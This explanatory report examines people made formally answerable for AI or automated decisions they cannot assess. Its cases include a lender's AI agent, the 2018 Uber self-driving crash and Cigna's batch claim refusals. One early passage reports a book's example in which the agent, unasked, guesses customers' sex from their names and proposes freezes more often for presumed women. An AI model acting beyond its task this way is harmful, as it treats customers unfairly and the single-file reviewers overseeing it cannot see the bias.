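# The liability servant problem: people made responsible for AI decisions they do not understand

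## What a liability servant is and when a signature becomes a shield

A liability servant is a person who must formally answer for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system without knowing enough about the case or the system to judge that output. This arises when an organisation lets software propose a decision and requires an employee or professional to approve it. Lenders, hospitals and insurers work this way, as do companies that use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps and can send messages or move money.

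*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an AI agent at a lender. It reads repayment histories, drafts reminders and, when it rates an account as risky, proposes freezing the account or escalating it to debt collection. An employee reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. Although each approval is recorded under the employee's name, the employee has time only to open the file and check that the customer's name matches, not to read several years of payments or call about a missed one.

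Reading more slowly would help the reviewer only to a limited extent. In the book's example, the agent also guesses from names whether account holders are women, although nobody asked it to, and the guess affects what it proposes. To show how an auditor could find this, Darapaneni and colleagues generated an artificial log of 6,000 accounts and planted the defect in it. Among accounts of equal risk, the agent proposed freezes and similar measures about six percentage points more often for people it took to be women. It guessed wrong on 902 accounts, and 314 of those received an adverse action. The gap appears only when someone compares thousands of files, and the reviewer sees them one at a time.

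### The term and its neighbours

"Liability servant" is not an established phrase in law or research, but three related phrases are. The best known is "moral crumple zone", which *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced for a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish developed the idea from accidents, including the death of a pedestrian struck by one of Uber's self-driving test cars, and noted that not every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. "Liability sponge" comes from earlier work by Elish and Tim Hwang, and means a person who absorbs legal and moral liability. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a crumple zone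 always protects some other party, while a sponge may protect nobody in particular. Writers on medicine use "liability sink" for a professional who ends up facing legal claims because courts look first to the last human who made a decision.

All of these describe what happens to a person after something has gone wrong, but a liability servant may hold the job for years before that happens.

Courts long called employees servants, and the master paid for harm the servant did at work. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a test of legal reasoning for language models, includes an English translation of Article 922 of the Greek Civil Code that uses the same terms, making the master liable for damage that the servant unlawfully causes in service. With a liability servant this is reversed, and someone junior bears the consequences of choices that more senior people made about which system to buy and how fast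 to run it.

In this report, the developer is the organisation that builds the AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. A reviewer is anyone who approves, signs or may overturn an output, whatever their job title, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output. "Human in the loop" means an arrangement in which a person must act before the output takes effect. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for any individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They include people who cannot influence the result, because lawmakers keep putting such people in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase in *Humanwashing* because they think it mostly serves to make a system sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes a company sound clean.

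### Liability, answerability and blame

Suppose the lender freezes the wrong account. The customer calls to ask why, and the employee who approved the freeze has to explain. This is answerability, the duty to give reasons to people who are entitled to ask for them. The customer has meanwhile missed a rent payment, and sues. If the customer wins, the defendant has liability, a legal duty to pay for a harm or to accept punishment or professional discipline for it. A newspaper then reports that a careless clerk caused the mistake. This is blame, a judgment by other people that somebody did wrong, which doesn't require a court ruling.

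These can fall on different people. The lender may pay while the clerk takes the blame, and perhaps neither can explain the freeze. Elish's article is about blame, particularly in American culture, and leaves theories of legal liability aside, though Elish argues that public ideas of fault can influence accident reports and, through them, formal proceedings. Elish cites a 1996 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed four obstacles to answerability in computing: many people contribute to a program, everyone expects bugs, it is easy to blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

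Philosophers since Aristotle have held that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had some control over what happened and knew what they were doing, or were in a position to know. Darapaneni and colleagues apply a version of this that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven first proposed for autonomous weapons, which requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to a human who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is named the responsible person but can do neither fails this test.

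Under the knowledge condition, ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have remedied it. A reviewer who had the full file and time to read it, but signed without reading, is negligent rather than a liability servant. A liability servant could not have read the file, or would not have been helped by reading it. Many reviewers fall between these two cases, with some time and some power, so their responsibility should also be a matter of degree.

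### What a reviewer has to understand

A reviewer does not have to understand every internal computation to avoid being a liability servant. Large AI systems run on billions of numbers, and even their developers cannot follow all the steps behind an output, so that standard would make every reviewer a liability servant and the term useless. The expert in Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault* compares AI to cars, whose safety can be judged by simple measures, and says that knowing whether an algorithm works in actual use, often with people using it, matters more than seeing inside it.

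That comparison settles whether to trust a system in general, but someone who signs off a single output needs to know more. They need to know the case itself, meaning the borrower's circumstances or the patient's history. They also need to know at least which facts drove the output and whether any of those facts was false or off limits. Finally, they need to know how the system typically fails, so that they can tell when to be suspicious. For the reviewer at the lender, a one-sentence warning that the agent guesses sex from names might work quite well.

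To know the case, a reviewer needs an independent basis, which is information other than the AI output that they can use to form a judgment. A radiologist has the scan, but a clerk who sees only a risk score and two buttons has nothing to check the score against, so overriding it would be a guess.

Approving an agent's actions is considerably more demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the person has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task, anticipate side effects, follow a multi-step plan and remember what the agent has already done. It also says current interfaces do not support this work.

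Having the system explain itself may not solve the problem. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain responsible for the final decision even though the system, by shifting their attention and confidence, has already shaped the judgment they think of as their own. The person therefore needs an independent basis for judging the output, and even that may not be enough.

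### Who really decides

Economists have terms for the difference between signing off on a decision and making it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from effective control over what gets decided. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) restates this distinction, defining formal authority as the right to implement one's preferred choice and real authority as the capacity to do so in practice.

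Aghion and Tirole's model has a boss and a subordinate, each of whom may or may not find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate does, the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing without information could be disastrous and the subordinate's interests at least partly overlap with the firm's. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible in this model. Real authority lies with whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give the subordinate more of it, and a reviewer with 300 proposals a day faces both.

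Much of this also applies when the subordinate is an AI system. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. A clerk who is offered "freeze" and "send to collection" will seldom think of "wait until payday".

The reassuring part of the model applies less well to liability servants. A boss who stays out of the details benefits because subordinates who do not expect a veto put more effort into finding things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* points out that a principal might even gain by remaining uninformed, as a way of promising not to interfere. Correcting a credit-scoring program does not reduce its effort, so a reviewer's ignorance brings very little benefit. The boss in the model also sits at the top of the hierarchy, and such bosses can usually replace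 a bad subordinate or reduce their own workload. A liability servant has formal authority over each output but none over the choice of system or the daily quota.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the resulting arrangement "fictional human oversight". The system appears to be under human supervision, but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. To detect this, they propose measuring the average review time per case, planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, and tracking how often reviewers override or escalate. Their article is a perspective piece, and they do not estimate how common the problem is. An override rate is also hard to interpret on its own, since a very low one could mean an inattentive reviewer or an excellent system. Planted errors are the better test,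 because the organisation knows the right answer in advance.

There is still a reasonable case for leaving formal authority with people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites 2020 work by Susan Athey and colleagues, who showed in a theoretical model that workers "fall asleep at the wheel", putting less effort into informing themselves, when the AI has the right to decide and often uses it. An organisation that values what its workers find out may do better to keep them in charge, even where the AI predicts more accurately. But this works only if having the final say gives workers a reason to inform themselves.

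### When careful reading pays

Whether it does can be put as a rough calculation. The numbers here are illustrative and come from no study. Let p be the chance that the AI output is wrong, d the chance that careful reading finds the error, a the chance that the reviewer can then correct it, L the reviewer's own loss if an error slips through, and c the cost to the reviewer of reading carefully. Reading saves the reviewer L only when there is an error, they find it and they can fix it. So it pays when

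p × d × a × L > c.

Suppose the AI errs in one case in a hundred, a reviewer who reads the case finds four in five errors and has full power to correct them, and reading takes ten minutes at $60 an hour, which costs $10. Then p × d × a is 0.01 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.008, and L has to exceed $10 divided by 0.008, or $1,250.

| Chance of AI error (p) | Chance reading finds it (d) | Chance of correcting it (a) | Loss (L) above which $10 of reading pays |
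|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 1 | $1,250 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 1 | $12,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | no amount is enough |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0 | no amount is enough |

As the system improves from one error in a hundred to one in a thousand, the penalty needed to keep the reviewer reading grows tenfold. Good systems therefore tend to get inattentive reviewers, even when the reviewers aren't lazy. The bottom two rows matter more here because they describe the liability servant, a reviewer who cannot spot the error or has no power to do anything about it. Heavier punishment makes such a reviewer suffer more but changes nothing else.

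The loss L also depends on the probability that the reviewer is penalized for a missed error. If that happens for only one missed error in four, the penalty in the first row has to be $5,000, not $1,250. Darapaneni and colleagues use an inequality of the same form for companies deciding whether to comply with India's data-protection law, and conclude that the chance of detection matters more there than the size of the fine.

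The reviewer also loses less from a mistake than other people do. Suppose a wrongly frozen account costs the customer $20,000 and the reviewer $500. Careful reading is then worth $160 per case to the customer (0.008 × $20,000) and $4 to the reviewer. At a cost of $10 per case, it is worth doing, but the reviewer has no selfish reason to do it.

A reviewer who misses a target or annoys a manager by overriding the AI loses something even when the override is correct. If that loss is equivalent to $500, catching an error saves the reviewer only L minus $500, and the threshold in the first row rises to $1,750.

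Real reviewers are not this calculating. Many read carefully out of conscience or professional pride, and hardly any know p. The calculation also doesn't show whether reading is feasible. Reading 300 proposals at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, so the lender's reviewer could not read every file even if a $2,000 penalty gave them good reason to.

### What a signature can protect an organisation from

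A formal approval becomes a liability shield when an organisation uses it to keep blame or legal claims away from those who built or deployed the system. This can happen without a deliberate scheme. Crootof and colleagues stress that law often shapes the human's role by accident, through rules that legislators wrote for other purposes. They identify three ways the law encourages organisations to add a human, whether or not that human is useful.

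Involving a human can take a system out of a stricter set of rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) attaches extra duties to significant decisions that are "solely" automated. Some scholars read this to mean that even nominal human involvement avoids those duties, although official guidance says token involvement is not enough. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act generally exempts software from approval as a medical device if it supports a health professional who can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a warning system at Duke University, worked closely with regulators to make sure that it qualified. As Crootof and colleagues observe, the exemption depends on what the designer intends, and nobody has to show that clinicians actually carry out the review.

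Liability rules can also give developers a reason to keep a human involved at the moment of decision. If claims go to that human, the developer benefits from having one there, even one with no effective way to change the result. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly assign liability for robot accidents to a human in the loop rather than to the people who designed or deployed the machine. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article that argues for moving liability to those designers and deployers, counts contractual limits on liability among the obstacles that separate the makers of AI products from the harm and reduce a claimant's chance of recovering anything. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives an example in which a medical chatbot recommends medicines that should not be combined, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become to catch the error.

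A signature can also protect the decision itself from legal challenge. Teachers in Houston challenged the secret formula that their school district used to evaluate them, and a federal court accepted that scores they could not check raised a problem of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Such a challenge is harder to bring when a human decision-maker is part of the process, because that person can at least state reasons.

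In a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. A human signature may restore some of that legitimacy even if the signer contributed nothing to the decision. Elish shows that after an accident, attention tends to fall on the nearest person, and the technology keeps its good reputation.

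A human reviewer may still legitimately bear responsibility, as Crootof and colleagues accept, if the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But the signature is just as effective a shield when the reviewer lacks these.

### What it usually cannot do

A deployer usually can't avoid paying damages by blaming its own employee. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) draws on the American Restatements (scholarly summaries of case law) to explain vicarious liability, which makes one party responsible for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer generally pays for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself, so a deployer that says its reviewer should have caught an error comes close to admitting liability.

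The employer may also face a claim for its own conduct. Negligent supervision covers a failure to train or supervise somebody who then causes harm, and a quota that leaves 96 seconds per case would be useful evidence of such a failure. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a deployer's accountability under the GDPR likewise does not move to the reviewer, and that many hasty approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed. They present this as a proposition because, by their account, no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's deployer and its reviewer.

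Vicarious liability has gaps, however. It covers only what employees do in the course of employment, and in *State Bank of India v. Shyama Devi* (1978) India's Supreme Court found that an employee's fraud fell outside that limit. It generally does not cover independent contractors, which makes a freelance reviewer a better shield than a salaried one. *Unsafe at any AUC* lists contractors and users among those onto whom "human in the loop" shifts liability. Even where vicarious liability applies, the employer can pay the damages but cannot take over the reviewer's criminal record or get back a lost licence. It also does not apply to the developer, who never employed the reviewer. So the signature tends to protect the developer's money better than the deployer's, and its main value to the deployer may lie in blame and regulation.

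### Telling a reviewer from a liability servant

Which of the two somebody is depends on the facts of their work, not on their job title or signature. Six questions reveal most of those facts.

1. What information did the person have about the case, apart from the AI output? With no independent basis, d in the calculation is close to zero.
2. How long did they have for each case, and how long would a proper look have taken?
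3. Were they competent to recognise this kind of error, in this field and from this system?
4. Did they have the authority to change or stop the outcome, and did their overrides stand?
5. What would disagreeing have cost them in pay, targets, standing or extra work?
6. Whom did the signature shield? It might be the developer, the deployer or a manager. Sometimes it is nobody, and the person who signed simply decided.

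## The safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee in the driver's seat, later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber. Vasquez's case is hard to judge by the six questions because she could see the road and brake at any time, but she was looking down.

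The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was doing 44 miles per hour.

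| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
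| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

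The pause at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. When a hazard called for sudden hard braking, the software waited one second without alerting the driver, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the driver took over. If the car could still avoid a crash after that second, it would brake. If it couldn't, it would only sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

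The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which commands should take priority, and left the Volvo system on.

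### The case against the driver

Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet. According to the NTSB's figures, a driver had to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so Vasquez had to notice the danger before then.

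The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, the street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked the view. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a blog post in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That overstates what the job required, which was to be watching the road already.

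Records from the streaming service Hulu show that Vasquez's account was playing the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. Footage from a camera facing her shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

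She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's log shows that she had not touched it. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, by the time of her plea, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, on her knee, so even on their account she was not watching the road.

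On the night of the crash, Vasquez was closer to a negligent reviewer than to a liability servant. She could see the road for herself through the windscreen and had full authority to stop the car. It is harder to say whether people can do this job reliably at all.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Steering a car gives a driver constant feedback, because the car starts to drift if they look away for a few seconds. When a car steers itself, the person watching it can look away and almost every time nothing happens, so after enough uneventful trips, looking away feels safe. In Vasquez's 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car signaled her to take over once.

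Researchers call the result automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom goes wrong. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, although the effect is weaker in simple tasks. Complacency also affects people who intend to pay attention, unlike the deliberate inattention in the earlier calculation.

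WIRED's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) gives two examples of inattention in self-driving cars. In 2013 Google let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. Employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google stopped the trial within weeks, after deciding that only full automation would be acceptable. Adam Caplinger, an Uber test driver in Pittsburgh, reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. When managers showed him the footage, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember.

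Complacency does not fully explain what Vasquez did. She put a phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, and *The Voice* played for the whole drive, which is different from her mind wandering after half an hour. The NTSB described her behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the investigators correctly identified an inevitable loss of vigilance after 72 routine laps and then inexplicably named the driver as the probable cause. The objection is persuasive about the job, since Uber could expect that some driver would eventually miss something. It is less persuasive about Vasquez, because playing a television show was a choice and not just a loss of vigilance.

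### What Uber knew about its drivers

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person. It said this let it run more cars, and told WIRED that cost was not a factor. Former employees remember managers telling them to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, said his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about the move to one person per car.

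Supervisors could have used the cars' camera recordings to see who was looking at a phone, but they rarely checked them, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and retrained nine and fired nine. With so few checks, other drivers probably broke the rule without being caught. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. In terms of the earlier calculation, drivers faced a small chance of a large penalty.

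Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers. According to WIRED, he complained that some drivers seemed poorly trained and were damaging cars nearly every other day, and he urged the company to put a second person back in each car.

Uber did so when it resumed testing in December 2018. It also installed cameras that alert the driver and report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and it limited drivers to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. These measures do not depend on finding more conscientious drivers, and Uber could have taken at least some of them earlier.

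### Who paid and who was punished

The safety board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised Uber's role instead. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority.

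Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and returned the case to the first office to consider other charges. The following month, investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving division.

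Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

Uber paid the family, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Polk did not explain her decision not to prosecute Uber, so it is unclear whether Vasquez's presence in the driver's seat spared the company. The evidence against Vasquez was easier to present because a jury could have watched a video of her looking down, whereas the case against Uber would have rested on staffing decisions, braking thresholds and footage that nobody reviewed.

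### Two older accidents

The pattern is older than self-driving cars. Elish, who called a person in this position a moral crumple zone, found it in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let water drain out. Backup pipes could not help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

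The operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. More than a third of the core melted. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Plant managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The presidential commission that investigated recognised these wider problems but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident, and newspapers blamed human error.

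These operators were much closer to being liability servants than Vasquez was. They were paying attention and had the authority to act, but the information they needed was missing or misleading.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. According to Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, a faulty device that Air France was already replacing on other aircraft caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves, made a series of errors and stalled it. Public discussion and the official report concentrated on those errors and treated the faulty device largely as an afterthought.

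### Whom people blame

Avery points out that Elish chose accidents that illustrate the argument, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Avery tested the idea with Americans eligible for jury service. In the main experiment, 30 people each read descriptions of 16 crashes that happened after a self-driving car told its driver to take over. The crashes varied in how long the driver had been in control, how difficult the situation was and how much recent practice the driver had. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

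The average was 12.5, and no single accident averaged above 28. Avery then replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, and in another version with the company that made it, using 30 new participants each time. The average was 12.5 in the developer version and 15.4 in the company version. Asking another 35 people about blame, legal liability or cause instead of fault made no significant difference. Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias", after the dropped ball in American football.

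Whether it is a bias depends on what the right answer is. In some of the stories, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, and blaming the driver in those cases seems reasonable. The participants also read that the AI had been proven in testing, heard no expert evidence about attention, and did not deliberate as a jury would. The stories also do not match the Tempe crash very closely, since Uber's software sounded its only alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

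Avery's second experiment has a better comparison. It described a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when about $5,000 would have been more usual. Half of the 130 participants read that the judge was following an AI's recommendation, and the rest read that it was a human expert's. The judge's duty to review the case was the same in both versions. Participants blamed the judge somewhat more for following the AI. On a scale where 0 meant that the judge was entirely at fault and 50 meant equal fault, the average was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. Avery suggests that this is because people do not see a machine as capable of moral judgment and are reluctant to fault it. Participants did rate the AI far lower on that capacity, but the statistical link between those ratings and how they assigned fault was weak.

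In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical cases in which a car under the shared control of two drivers, human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. But when a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in the Tempe crash, people blamed the machine less.

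More recent evidence seems to point the other way. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades, run by TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment. Respondents read about a flawed safety procedure that led to a serious injury. Each was randomly told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. For the unreviewed AI draft, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document.

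However, nobody in that version had accepted the job of checking the AI. When the draft had been reviewed, the share of people who blamed leaders or the safety department fell to 39%, which was also lower than the 49% for a procedure written by a person. Tilo does not report whom the others blamed, so it is unclear whether blame shifted to the reviewer. Adding a review reduced the blame on the organisation, even though the procedure was just as wrong and the injury just as serious.

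In the same survey, 74% of company leaders said that AI-drafted safety documents were independently reviewed before use, compared with 23% of safety professionals.

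## Insurance doctors who signed refusals in seconds

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused hundreds of thousands of claims without opening a patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The reporters relied on internal documents and on former Cigna doctors and executives, several of them anonymous. Cigna disputes their account, and two class actions over the practice are ongoing.

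### Why a doctor had to sign

Many US states require an insurer's own doctor, known as a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgment. Traditionally, a nurse screened the claim first. Former executives said a refusal handled this way could cost a few hundred dollars, about the price of many routine tests, so Cigna often just paid for the test.

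Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who joined Cigna to find savings, introduced a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". His team listed certain tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software then compared the procedure code on a bill with the diagnosis code. If the two matched, Cigna paid automatically. If they didn't, the claim went into a batch, and a medical director refused the whole batch with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

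PxDx removed the expensive part of the review but still required a doctor's signature. A former executive who helped devise the system said colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey area, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals. He had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer sided with van Terheyden and Cigna paid.

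PxDx compared codes with a list that people had written, and did not use machine learning. A doctor could look at the list and see exactly why a claim had failed, so in that respect the signers were better off than they would be with a modern AI system. But they lacked knowledge of the patient. Two doctors said that the claims did not even show race or gender. The doctors therefore had no independent basis for disagreeing with the software, and a more sophisticated program would not have changed that.

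### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's first refusal turned down 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

The total of 100 hours limits how many claims the doctors can have read properly, however unevenly they divided their time. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, they had time for at most 600 files, or 0.2% of the 300,000, even if the other refusals took no time. If it takes one minute, the limit is 2%. Anyone who knows the number of decisions and the hours worked can do this calculation without finding out what a reviewer was thinking.

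A quick refusal doesn't always mean that the reviewer failed. A duplicate bill takes a moment to reject, and an insurer could argue that a mismatched code is similar, because doctors already used their judgment when they decided which diagnoses justify a test. That is a reasonable defence of an automatic rule but a poor one of a letter signed by a doctor, which suggests to the patient that somebody considered the case. Signing without considering the case also leaves nobody to notice when the rule doesn't fit a patient.

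### Cigna's reply

When ProPublica asked whether PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" but declined to elaborate. In a later statement, Cigna said that PxDx is simple sorting technology with no algorithms, AI or machine learning, and that it covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The software approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks, and medical directors review those whose codes don't match. By then, patients have already had the treatment. Most pay nothing extra after a refusal, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for it. Doctors can also resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

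Some of this limits the harm PxDx could do. Nobody went without a blood test because of it, and many refusals probably ended in a corrected code. However, the 94% figure describes claims that no doctor needed to see. If the remaining 6% amounted to 300,000 refusals in two months, PxDx was checking about five million claims in that time. Cigna says medical directors reviewed the 6%, but its statement does not explain how anyone could review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

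Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which automatically refuses claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system catches coding errors and does not refuse payment on medical grounds. In its answer to one of the lawsuits, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary, a judgment that state laws reserve for clinicians.

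Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims, but they received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, and it does not say whether a doctor who wanted to open a file could have.

### What real review would cost

Muney objected that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. The table estimates how many doctors it would take to review 300,000 refusals in two months. It assumes, for illustration, that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in that period and costs $150 an hour.

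| Time per file | Total hours | Full-time doctors | Cost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 | $0.05 |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 | 31 | $5 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 | $12.50 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 | 156 | $25 |

Muney was right about the hiring. Spending ten minutes on each file would take 156 doctors instead of a third of one, and would cost about $45 million a year. But that is about $25 per file, which is not much to spend on deciding whether to pay a $350 bill.

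Before adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Ten minutes of a doctor's time would have cost $25, while the traditional process would have cost $200 or more, which is more than the saving. Cigna could therefore probably have afforded a brief but real review of these claims, provided that the patient's records were easy to open. Doctors who read the files would have approved some of the claims, which would also have reduced the saving.

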